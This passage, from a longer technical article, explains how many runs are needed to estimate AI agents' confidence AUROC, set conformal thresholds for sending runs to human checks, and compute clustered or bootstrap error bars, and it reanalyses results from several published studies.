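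The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that the scores follow a particular distribution, and they treat the two outcomes slightly differently. For the same 50 runs, the interval is ±0.15 if successes take the place of the diseased patients, and ±0.16 if the scores are normally distributed. The largest figure is the safest for planning.

The next table applies the formula to two agents whose scores both have a true AUROC of 0.7. One succeeds on 70% of its tasks and the other on 95%.

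| Runs | Failures at 70% success | 95% interval | Failures at 95% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | ±0.17 | 3 | ±0.34 |
| 100 | 30 | ±0.12 | 5 | ±0.26 |
| 300 | 90 | ±0.07 | 15 | ±0.15 |
| 1,000 | 300 | ±0.04 | 50 | ±0.08 |

Evaluating an agent's confidence therefore takes more runs when the agent rarely fails. At 95% success, collecting 50 failures takes 1,000 runs, and an interval of ±0.07 takes about 1,400, compared with 280 for the agent that succeeds 70% of the time. The extra successes narrow the interval very little. With 15 failures, going from 35 successes to an unlimited number narrows it only from ±0.17 to ±0.15, whereas 20 more failures would narrow it to ±0.12. For an agent that rarely succeeds, successes are the scarce runs, so adding them helps most.

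A confidence score that is expensive to compute can therefore be tested on only some of the successes. Suppose the airline has 300 labelled runs, 15 of them failures. Scoring all 15 failures and 60 randomly chosen successes gives an interval of ±0.16, compared with ±0.15 for scoring all 300 runs. The successes need to be random because 60 unusually easy ones would make the score look better than it is.

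Many agents' confidence scores have an AUROC below 0.7, which makes them harder to distinguish from chance. If the true AUROC is 0.6 and the agent succeeds 70% of the time, a test at the 5% level detects that the score is better than chance in about 20% of studies with 50 runs, 35% with 100 and 78% with 300.

### What clinical researchers require

Medical statisticians have faced this problem for longer. A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of a condition such as pre-eclampsia, and researchers validate it on new patients before doctors rely on it. They call the AUROC the c statistic and the predicted outcome an event. Their best-known rule is that a validation study needs at least 100 events and 100 non-events. *External Validation Study of First Trimester Obstetric Prediction Models (Expect Study I)*, a study protocol, attributes the rule to Vergouwe and colleagues (2005)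 and shows how large a sample it requires when events are rare. If a complication affects 4% of pregnancies, 100 events require about 2,500 women, and the researchers planned to recruit 2,750 to allow for dropouts. By the same rule, an agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks would need about 2,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

The rule is popular, but the evidence for it is narrow. According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a literature review, its proponents suggested it for a logistic regression model with six predictors. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) reached a similar number in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. They drew samples of different sizes from a large set of real patient data, measured how six published models performed on them, and recommended at least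 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Others ask for 200 events and 200 non-events for a calibration curve, and *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice that more than 250 of each is preferable for detecting small but important differences.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue against using any such number except as a starting point. Precision also depends on the model's true performance and the spread of its predictions, so a fixed number can be too small for one model and larger than necessary for another. To show the danger of small samples, they simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They generated the outcomes so that the model was perfectly calibrated. Even so, among patients with a predicted risk of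 90%, the estimated risk ranged from about 60% to 100% between studies.

In place of a rule they recommend four calculations for a yes-or-no outcome:

1. the ratio of observed to expected events
2. the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious
3. the c statistic
4. the net benefit of acting on the predictions

For each, the researcher states the expected value and an acceptable interval width, and the largest of the four sample sizes becomes the minimum. The expected values can come from the study that developed the model, but it is sensible to try less favourable ones too. For the c statistic, Riley and colleagues use Robert Newcombe's variant of the Hanley-McNeil formula, which treats the two outcomes alike. The covid-19 model had an expected c statistic of 0.77, and 43% of patients deteriorated. With those values, an interval of ±0.05 requires about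 350 patients, of whom 150 deteriorate.

This approach is easier to apply to agents than the rules are. For an airline whose agent succeeds 70% of the time and whose score has an expected AUROC of 0.7, measuring the AUROC to within ±0.10 takes about 140 runs with 42 failures, and ±0.05 takes about 550 runs with 165 failures. If the airline only wants to know whether the score is worth using, ±0.10 is enough, and waiting for 100 failures would take more than twice as many runs. If it needs ±0.05, 100 failures are too few.

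The clinical figures rest on two assumptions that may not hold for agents. The first is that observations are independent. Patients usually are, but five failures on the same booking task are not. The second is that scores are continuous. A clinical model combines age, blood pressure and other measurements into finely graded risks, while a language model may write 0.95 on most of its runs. Many pairs are then tied, which makes the Hanley-McNeil approximations less reliable. Computing the interval from the runs themselves, by DeLong's method or a bootstrap, avoids the problem with ties.

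### Comparing two scores on the same runs

An airline often has to choose between two scores, such as the agent's own stated confidence and the opinion of a second model that reviews the run. Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson published the standard test for this in 1988. It uses the same runs for both scores and works as follows:

1. For each successful run, find the share of failures that it outscores, counting a tie as half.
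2. For each failed run, find the share of successes that outscore it.
3. Do the same with the second score, and subtract the first score's shares from the second's, run by run.
4. Divide the variance of these differences among the successes by the number of successes, do the same for the failures, and add the two results. The square root is the standard error of the difference in AUROC.
5. Divide the difference in AUROC by its standard error. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

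The ten airline runs from the first section had an AUROC of 0.905 because run 6, a failure, outscored two successes. Suppose a second score gives run 6 a confidence of 0.75 and leaves the other nine confidences unchanged, which raises the AUROC to 1. Only three runs have nonzero differences: 0.333 for each of the two successes and 0.286 for run 6. The improvement is 0.095 with a standard error of 0.113, a ratio of 0.84, so with ten runs even a perfect ranking is not significantly better than the original one.

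Using the same runs saves money in two ways. Each run serves both scores, which halves the number of runs. Chance also tends to affect both scores alike. If the sample happens to contain several failures that look like successes, both AUROCs fall, and much of that error disappears in the subtraction. The formula for the variance of the difference shows this:

Var(A₁ − A₂) = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

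The correlation between the two estimated AUROCs over repeated samples is r, which is usually positive when the scores agree about which runs look doubtful. The table gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference with 80% probability at the 5% level, using Hanley-McNeil standard errors. Its last two columns assume r = 0 and r = 0.5.

| Success rate | True AUROCs | Separate runs for each score (total) | Same runs, r = 0 | Same runs, r = 0.5 |
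|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 and 0.80 | 990 | 500 | 250 |
| 70% | 0.70 and 0.75 | 4,260 | 2,130 | 1,070 |
| 95% | 0.70 and 0.80 | 5,070 | 2,540 | 1,270 |
| 95% | 0.70 and 0.75 | 21,500 | 10,800 | 5,400 |

With 100 runs, a 70% success rate and r = 0.5, a study has about a 42% chance of detecting an AUROC difference of 0.10 and about a 14% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. With 50 runs, an observed difference must be at least 0.16 to be significant, so a significant result would overstate a true difference of 0.10 by more than half.

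A correlation of 0.5 is a common planning assumption, but it can be too generous for agents. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compares many confidence scores on the same agent runs. Some are self-assessments, where the model reads the record of its run and judges whether it succeeded. Others are consistency scores, where the agent does the task three more times and the score measures how much those runs agree with the original. For five agents on 50 airline tasks, the paper gives intervals for the best score of each type and for the difference between them. Solving the formula above for r gives values between −0.10 and 0.23, with an average of about 0.05. These are rough estimates from small samples, but they suggest using the r = 0 column to compare a self-assessment with a consistency score.

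Scores built from the same material are more strongly correlated. For the agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, two consistency scores used the same three extra runs. One had a judge model decide whether the outcomes matched (AUROC 0.868), and the other checked the closing messages for contradictions (0.832). The interval for the difference between the two AUROCs was ±0.11, slightly narrower than the ±0.12 for the first alone, which is possible only if their errors are substantially correlated.

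Whether two AUROCs differ significantly sometimes depends on r. Kaddour and colleagues scored the same coding runs in two ways and found AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.55, which differ by 2.3 standard errors if r is 0.5 and by 1.6 if r is 0. Finding out whether the difference is significant would require the run-by-run scores.

### Which published differences hold up?

Bouchard and Chauhan's airline comparison is the easiest to judge because they report paired intervals. The five agents succeeded on between 20% and 74% of the 50 tasks, so each had only 10 to 24 runs with the rarer outcome. The best consistency score beat the best self-assessment for every agent, by 0.08 to 0.44. Only the largest difference, 0.44 for Qwen3.5-9B, has an interval that excludes zero (0.24 to 0.61). For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of 0.18 has an interval from −0.04 to 0.40.

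All five differences point the same way, but how the scores were chosen weakens this evidence. For each agent, Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best of six consistency scores and the best of two self-assessments, then compared the two on the same 50 tasks they had used to pick them. With six scores to choose from instead of two, the best consistency score is more likely to look good by chance, and the intervals don't account for this. The difference of 0.44 is too large to explain this way. Confirming the others would take new tasks, and the researchers describe small differences as suggestive.

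The same problem affects the paper's wider results. Across five agents and four sets of tasks, the best score was significantly better than chance in 18 of 20 cases. But each best score was picked from 22, and if all 22 were useless and independent, at least one would pass that test 43% of the time. The scores overlap, so the true probability is lower, and many of the winning AUROCs are well above 0.7, which luck rarely produces.

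Their intervals are also close to those from the Hanley-McNeil formula. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use over several turns, one agent failed 92, and a confidence score had an AUROC of 0.70. Bootstrapping, which resamples the tasks, gives an interval of ±0.08, and the formula gives about ±0.07. For the AUROC of 0.868 on the airline tasks, with 13 failures, the bootstrap gives ±0.12 and the formula ±0.13.

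A high AUROC can be established with few runs of the rarer outcome, whether that is success or failure. The agent based on gpt-oss-20b succeeded on only 10 of the 200 tool-use tasks, yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.833, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.91. The formula predicts a similar width because the standard error shrinks as the AUROC approaches 1. So a small number of failures or successes is a reason to check the interval, but not to discard the result.

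Citing limited resources, Oh and colleagues ran each of 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks once per model instead of the benchmark's usual four times. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 52% of the telecom tasks. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.685, and a score computed from the probabilities the model gave to its own words had an AUROC of 0.624. By the formula, the first has an interval of ±0.10, so stated confidence does carry information about these runs. But the two AUROCs differ by only 0.061, and even if r were 0.5, the difference would have to be about 0.10 to be significant, so we can't tell from these data which score is better.

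Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of the same telecom tasks, so only four of its runs failed. Its three reported AUROCs, 0.580, 0.645 and 0.664, each have an interval of roughly ±0.30. If the agent had given one failed run the highest confidence instead of the lowest, the AUROC would have dropped by 0.25. Four failures are too few to judge or rank these scores, even though the number of tasks is the same as for GPT-4.1.

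Zhang and colleagues tested an uncertainty method on 140 simulated household tasks. The agent records its doubts and reconsiders a step when its confidence is low. The AUROC of the last step's confidence was 0.913 for a standard agent and 0.968 with the method, and the success rate rose from 63.6% to 74.3%. Because the method changes what the agent does, the two AUROCs come from different runs with different failures, 51 for the standard agent and 36 for the new one, so DeLong's paired test doesn't apply. If the samples are treated as independent, the difference of 0.055 has a standard error of 0.035 and is not significant. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 460 tasks for each agent.

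They also combined the step scores by average and by minimum, and repeated the experiment on 140 tasks in a simulated online shop. The new method had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons. By the same calculation, two of the six differences are significant at the 5% level when tested individually, but neither is after correcting for six tests. The six comparisons are also not independent, because the three ways of combining step scores use the same runs. The improvement is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. The evidence is somewhat stronger than this calculation suggests if the shared tasks make the two agents' AUROCs correlate.

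The best-supported difference in the household results, though their paper does not emphasise it, is between the last step's confidence and the other two scores. Among the standard agent's 140 runs, the last step's confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.783 for the average over all steps and 0.667 for the lowest step. These three scores do come from the same runs, and the last step's lead over each of the others is significant even if r is 0. But the last step's confidence had the highest ECE of the three, so an airline with such an agent would use it to rank runs for checking and recalibrate it before quoting it as a probability.

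## How many runs does a conformal threshold need?

An airline that ranks its agent's runs by confidence score still has to choose the score above which a booking goes through without a staff check. Suppose it wants at most 10% of failed runs to get through. A conformal threshold can enforce this limit with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one. If the agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks, about 30 labelled runs are enough to set the threshold, but the airline needs more before relying on it, because another 30 runs could give a very different threshold.

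### Ranking the failing runs

The usual way to set it is split conformal prediction, which uses labelled runs that played no part in building the confidence score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain it mainly for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. The same steps work for screening runs:

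1. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of failing runs that get through.
2. Collect n failing runs and sort their confidence scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Accept a new run without a check only if its confidence is above the threshold.

With 50 failing runs and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th lowest score. If the next run is also a failure, of the same kind as the other 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it lands in one of the five places above the threshold, a chance of 5/51, or 9.8%. The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new run. Without it, the threshold would be the 45th lowest score, and the chance would be 6/51, or 11.8%.

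The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old failures and the new one is equally likely. Independent runs on tasks from the same source satisfy it. The assumption fails if the airline switches the agent to a new model, or calibrates on test tasks that are easier than its customers' requests. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, shows how badly this can go. He calibrated classifiers of network traffic on one dataset and used them on another. In all 12 tests the prediction sets missed the right answer every time, even where the classifier's accuracy was still as high as 78%. (Weighted conformal methods can correct for some differences of this kind, which matters when an evaluator borrows runs from another agent.)

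The rank k cannot be larger than n, so the method needs at least 1/α − 1 failing runs. That is 9 for α = 0.1, 19 for 0.05 and 99 for 0.01. With fewer, no score has rank k, and the only safe rule is to accept nothing. The ten airline runs from the first section include three failures, with confidence scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80, so the smallest α they allow is 1/4. The threshold is then 0.90, and the five runs at 0.95 are accepted.

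Only failing runs provide calibration scores, so the airline has to collect many more runs than it uses. At 70% success, 9 failures take 30 runs on average, 19 take about 63, 50 take about 167 and 99 take 330. The number of failures varies by chance, so an airline that wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least nine should plan 45 runs.

A threshold that accepts at most 10% of failing runs can still leave more than 10% failures among the accepted runs. If the scores have an AUROC of 0.7 and follow normal distributions with equal spread for successes and failures, a threshold that accepts 10% of the failures accepts about 29% of the successes. Out of 1,000 requests, 700 of which the agent handles correctly, the airline would accept about 206 successes and 30 failures, so about 13% of the accepted bookings would be wrong. If the success rate fell to 50% and the score distributions stayed the same,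 the threshold would still accept 10% of the failures, but about a quarter of the accepted bookings would be wrong.

The limit holds even if the scores are useless. If they were random numbers, the threshold would accept 10% of the failures and 10% of the successes, and staff would check nearly everything. Tied scores can have a similar effect. If the agent reports 0.99 on more than 10% of its failing runs and never reports a higher score, the threshold will usually be 0.99 and no run will get through. The airline could accept runs at the threshold as well as above it, but then the limit would no longer hold.

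### How far one threshold can miss

The 10% is an average over all the sets of failing runs that the airline might have collected, and the airline has only one of them. Coverage here means the share of all future failing runs that a given threshold stops. If the scores have no ties, coverage follows a known distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

To see why, we can replace each failing run's score with the share of all failing runs that score lower. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of n such shares has this Beta distribution. The distribution's mean is k/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α. The table shows its spread for α = 0.1.

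| Failing runs | Total runs at 70% success | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that more than 15% of failures get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 20 | 67 | 6.3 points | 18% |
| 50 | 167 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 333 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3,333 | 0.9 points | under 0.1% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration scores for most purposes, because coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92% for a 90% target. That is reasonable for labelled photographs, but an airline that calibrates on failing runs would need 3,333 runs to collect 1,000 failures if its agent fails 30% of the time, or 20,000 if it fails 5% of the time. With 100 failing runs, the standard deviation of coverage is about three percentage points, which may be precise enough for deciding which bookings to check.

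*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while its lower tail determines how often a calibration set leads to poor coverage. For this reason, *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions whether the guarantee is clinically relevant. A hospital that calibrated on an unlucky sample may get prediction sets that cover poorly, even if coverage is good on average over other samples.

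Experiments with real scores agree closely with the theory. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tests a guard that flags claims their citations don't support. Its threshold comes from the scores of unsupported claims alone, just as the airline's comes from failing runs. With 25 such scores and a target of 90%, the guard caught 92.2% of unsupported claims on average over 1,000 random splits of the data. The rank formula predicts 24/26, or 92.3%. A threshold at the plain 90th percentile, without the "+ 1", caught only 84.8%. With 200 scores, the corrected threshold caught 90.1% and the plain one 89.6%, so the correction matters mainly for small samples.

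In one experiment in *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a small language model answered school mathematics problems, and a threshold limited confident wrong answers to 10% of all problems. Over 20 random splits, the standard deviation of this share was 4.0 points with 50 calibration problems, 2.9 with 100 and 1.1 with 500. The Beta distribution gives 4.1, 3.0 and 1.3. A larger calibration set made the threshold more predictable but not much better on average. The model answered an average of 77% of problems with 50 calibration problems and 80% with 500, while the standard deviation fell from 8.3 points to 2.0.

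In that experiment, every problem counts towards the calibration size because the limit applies to all problems, not only those the model got wrong. An airline could set its limit the same way, but that would not reduce the number of runs it needs. If its agent fails 30% of the time, letting through 10% of failures means letting through a failure in 3% of all runs. A 3% limit needs at least 33 runs, about as many as it takes to collect nine failures.

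A threshold can have good coverage on average and still fail completely for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of prediction sets that are always right for 90% of people and never right for the other 10%. If one failed run in ten is a group booking, a screen that lets through every failed group booking and stops every other failure exactly meets the airline's limit. Setting a separate threshold for each type of request solves this, but each type then needs at least nine failures. For five equally common types with the same failure rate, that means at least 150 runs.

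### A guarantee for the threshold in hand

A cautious airline would rather have 95% confidence that its current threshold lets through at most 10% of failing runs. The simplest way to get this is to set the threshold at the highest confidence score among the n failing calibration runs. That threshold lets through more than 10% of failures only if all n scores come from the lowest 90% of failing runs' scores, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. This probability is 39% with nine failing runs, 9.8% with 22 and 4.7% with 29, so 22 failing runs give 90% confidence and 29 give 95%. At a 70% success rate, collecting that many failures takes about 73 and 97 total runs on average. For 95% confidence, a 5% limit requires 59 failing runs and a 1% limit requires 299.

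With more failures than this, the highest score is stricter than necessary. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose a better rank. The paper deals with fast approximations to slow engineering simulations, where labelled data are as scarce as agent runs. In its tests with 100 calibration scores and a target of 90%, about 46% of ordinary conformal predictors had coverage below 90%, and about 10% had coverage below 86%.

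Their correction keeps the conformal procedure but changes the rank. The evaluator picks a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then uses the Beta distribution to find the lowest rank at which coverage reaches the minimum with that confidence. For 100 scores, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, this is the 96th score instead of the 91st. (Their printed equation for the search sets the chance of falling short to 95%, the confidence level, but their stated guarantee requires 5%.) *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which concerns the states that a physical system can reach, uses the same distribution to calculate in advance how many calibration examples a chosen confidence level requires.

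Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors are more conservative than ordinary ones, so the airline would send more good runs to staff. The next table shows how many, again assuming normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.7. The ordinary threshold aims to let through at most 10% of failures on average, and the stricter one aims to do so with 95% confidence.

| Runs | Failing runs | Ordinary threshold | Successes accepted | Stricter threshold | Successes accepted |
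|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 15th score | 19% | none exists | – |
| 100 | 30 | 28th score | 28% | 30th score | 12% |
| 300 | 90 | 82nd score | 29% | 86th score | 19% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 271st score | 29% | 279th score | 24% |

With 100 runs, the stricter threshold rejects more than half of the successes that the other threshold accepts, and with 1,000 runs it rejects about a sixth. The two thresholds converge as the sample grows.

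If the cost is too high, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest lowering either the minimum coverage or the confidence level. With 30 failing runs, the ordinary threshold at the 28th score gives 96% confidence that at most 20% of failures get through. An airline with 100 runs can keep that threshold and state this weaker limit alongside the 10% average. With 50 runs and 15 failures, even a threshold at the highest score gives 95% confidence only that at most 18% of failures get through.

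### Runs with many steps

So far the airline has judged each run after it ended. It may prefer to interrupt the agent when a step looks doubtful, before anything reaches the database. It would then need to limit false alarms, which interrupt runs that would have succeeded. The threshold for false alarms comes from successful runs, which are easier to collect when the agent usually succeeds. If 70% of runs succeed, collecting nine successes takes about 13 runs.

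If each step of a ten-step run has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, false alarms interrupt 65% of successful runs. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α across the steps, so at α = 0.1 each of the ten steps gets 0.01. A limit of 0.01 requires at least 99 successful runs, or about 141 runs in all. Each run supplies only one score for the tenth step, so the 99 scores must come from different runs. If only half of the successful runs have a tenth step, the minimum doubles.

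The Bonferroni correction is valid however the steps depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary when errors at different steps tend to occur in the same runs. Li tested it on a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the kind of attack. With α = 0.1, both steps were covered in 92.7% of cases on average over 12 configurations, against a target of 90%. When enough cases were labelled for both steps, directly measuring how often at least one step missed the right answer gave a limit 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni's. With too few such cases, the measured limit was looser than Bonferroni's. Combining separate limits for each step with a bound on how often both miss together gave a limit only 0.6% tighter than Bonferroni's on average.

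The alternative is to give each run a single score, taken from its worst step. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, do this for robots that plan with a language model. For each calibration task, they record the lowest confidence the model gives the correct action at any step, and they set the threshold from these values. On a new task, the robot acts on its own when exactly one action passes the threshold and otherwise asks a person. Every step passes if the worst one does, so the guarantee covers the whole plan, and the minimum number of calibration runs doesn't grow with the number of steps.

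An airline could set its alarm the same way. It would record the lowest step confidence in each of nine successful runs, take the lowest of those nine values, and interrupt a new run as soon as any step falls below it. A run that would have succeeded has a one in ten chance of being interrupted, whether it has five steps or fifty. Splitting α would take 99 successful runs for the ten-step case. Li also recommends a joint score like this whenever the evaluator can see the scores of every step on the same runs. Splitting is for systems whose parts come from different suppliers and show only whether each part passed or failed.

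The worst-step score also makes the exchangeability assumption easier to defend, because with one score per run, only the runs have to be exchangeable. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's steps depend on its history, and that its earlier decisions change the situations it meets later. Fifty runs of ten steps therefore don't give 500 exchangeable scores. The guarantee still holds if an alarm interrupts a run, because up to the first alarm the run is the same as it would have been without monitoring.

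A long run has more chances to contain a doubtful step, so a threshold on the lowest step confidence causes false alarms mostly on long and complicated requests. The lowest step confidence may also separate good runs from bad ones poorly. In the household experiment by Zhang and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.667, compared with 0.913 for the last step's confidence. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold that lets through 10% of failures would accept about 25% of successes using the lowest step and 74% using the last one.

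If the airline decides after the run has ended, it should therefore use whichever run-level score ranks runs best. It doesn't need to split α even if it requires every step to pass its own threshold, because a failing run is accepted only if all its steps pass. The worst-step score is useful when the airline has to decide in the middle of a run.

### Small calibration sets in robotics

Robotics researchers often calibrate on very few runs because each one takes time on real hardware. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) raise an alarm when a robot's camera images look unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain at the same time. They set the thresholds using only successful runs, since provoking failures could endanger the robot and its surroundings. They used 50 runs for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of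 two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair.

These sets are too small for some of the target levels they tested. Their results are averages over ten levels, which require 90% to 99% of successful runs to finish without a false alarm. Ten calibration runs are enough for the 90% level, but the 91% level needs 11. Fifty runs are enough for 98% but not 99%.

They compared three kinds of threshold. A constant threshold on each run's worst step left 87% of successful runs without an alarm, and a band that varies over time but covers the whole run left 84%, both below the average target of 94.5%. Two likely reasons are the small samples and the difference between the runs, since the test runs included scenes with altered objects or starting positions while the calibration runs came from familiar scenes. They also trained the detector of unfamiliar images on the same runs that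 set the thresholds. They acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs, but found that reusing the same runs worked well in their experiments.

The third kind of threshold used a separate cut-off for each moment of the run, without splitting α across the moments. Only 65% of successful runs stayed free of alarms, as expected when every moment brings another chance of a false alarm. This threshold also caught 91% of the failures, compared with 59% for the constant threshold and 72% for the band. Römer and colleagues chose it for their main results because it did best on a measure that rewards early detection. That can be a sensible choice for a robot near people, but the stated level no longer indicates how many good runs the alarm will interrupt.

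Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, use the plain quantile without the small-sample correction, and therefore call their level approximate. They train the detector on half of their demonstrations and split the other half between setting the shape of the alarm band and setting its width, so the width rests on only a fraction of the data. The alarm flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps with α = 0.05, and between 10% and 15% with α = 0.99. They conclude that the achieved rates don't match the stated level. Much of the gap probably arises because the band is built to limit the share of normal runs with any alarm, while these percentages count steps. At α = 0.99, nearly every normal run may contain an alarm even if most of its steps do not.

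## Does a long run count as many observations, and how are error bars computed?

An agent that states its confidence at each of 50 steps produces 5,000 confidence scores in 100 runs. Each run succeeds or fails only once, so the evaluator compares all 50 scores from a run with the same label. If the agent gets lucky in one run, all 50 scores look too low. For measuring calibration, the 5,000 scores therefore give little more information than the 100 outcomes.

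### The design effect

Statisticians use the word cluster for a group of observations that are not independent, such as the steps of one run. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If each observation has variance σ², the sum of m independent ones has variance mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the total is mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect.

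Suppose the airline's agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence on average, but its confidence varies randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a single report, confidence minus label has a variance of 0.22, of which 0.21 comes from the label and 0.01 from the confidence. Two reports from the same run share the label, so ρ is 0.21/0.22, or about 0.95. With 50 reports per run, the design effect is about 48, and the 5,000 reports are as informative as 105 independent ones. An evaluator who ignores the clustering would calculate a standard error of 0.007 for the signed gap instead of the correct 0.046. With that smaller standard error, a test at the 5% level would find a significant gap in 78% of studies, although the agent has no average gap.

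Repeated runs of one task are less alike, because their labels can differ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains the intraclass correlation, ρ, as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on the same task, and 0 if all tasks are equally hard. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office assistants in simulated workspaces, reports a value of 0.48 from a pilot. If the airline runs 60 tasks five times each and its agent behaves similarly, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.48 = 2.92, so the 300 runs give as much information as about 103 independent runs. The 95% interval around a success rate of 70% widens from ±5 to ±9 percentage points. The estimate of ρ is uncertain when there are few tasks, because a small set may not include the full range of difficulty.

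This calculation estimates how the agent would do on new tasks. If the airline only wanted to know how the agent does on these 60 tasks, differences between tasks would add no uncertainty, and the interval would be about ±4 points.

Differences between tasks can also inflate an AUROC. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time on half of the tasks and 45% of the time on the other half. A score that is high on every easy task and low on every hard one has an AUROC of 0.80 over all runs. But the score is the same for every run of a given task, so its within-task AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports both the overall and the within-task AUROC for this reason. The within-task AUROC can only use tasks with at least one success and one failure, which may leave far fewer runs than the total.

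### Resampling runs, tasks and fitted curves

The design effect applies to averages. For other measures, such as AUROC, the bootstrap is usually easier. In its ordinary form it has four steps:

1. Draw as many runs as there are in the sample, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the measure on the drawn runs.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
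4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

For the ten airline runs from the first section, this gives an interval from about −0.06 to 0.47 for the signed gap of 0.195. The interval includes zero, which agrees with the earlier tests of the same runs.

The cluster bootstrap changes only what the evaluator draws. If the agent reports its confidence at every step, the evaluator draws whole runs and keeps all the reports in each. If the agent repeats tasks, the evaluator draws whole tasks and keeps all their runs. *ClawsBench* averages the results of each task's repeats, resamples the tasks 10,000 times and takes the two percentiles. It calls this conservative, but the interval for its 20 non-safety tasks is probably slightly too narrow, because the bootstrap doesn't account for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from so few tasks. The usual small-sample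 correction would widen the interval by about 10%.

When results are pooled across several models that attempt the same tasks, the task is also the safer unit to resample, because a task that is hard for one model is often hard for another. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* mainly resamples model-task pairs instead. To compare two scores on the same runs, it uses the same resamples for both, which preserves the correlation between them.

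A further source of uncertainty arises if the evaluator has fitted something to the runs, such as a recalibration curve. Other runs would have produced a different curve. The nested bootstrap includes this variation by refitting every curve in every resample:

1. Draw whole runs, or whole tasks, with replacement.
2. Split them into parts, keeping all copies of the same original run in the same part.
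3. Fit the curve on some parts, apply it to the others, and rotate until every drawn run has a recalibrated score.
4. Compute the measure, repeat the procedure, and take the percentiles as before.

The rule about copies in step 2 keeps a curve from being scored on a duplicate of a run it was fitted to, which would make the curve look better than it is.

### What refitting changed in one study

Lin and colleagues applied this to real agents. In their main experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. At each step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct, which produced 954 reports. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. They pooled the reports into ten bins to calculate an ECE and resampled whole runs 2,000 times to compute the intervals.

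They compared the stated probability with four other scores. One was the same probability after recalibration, and another multiplied together the agent's confidences in its individual steps. The remaining two were baselines that did not use the agent's stated confidence. The first predicted success from the step number alone, and the second also used the total length of the run, which is known only when the run ends.

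| Score | ECE | 95% interval without refitting | 95% interval with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.125 | 0.102 to 0.165 | 0.102 to 0.165 |
| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.018 to 0.076 | 0.017 to 0.133 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.060 to 0.132 | 0.059 to 0.130 |
| Step number | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.083 | 0.025 to 0.127 |
| Step number and run length | 0.097 | 0.066 to 0.154 | 0.061 to 0.168 |

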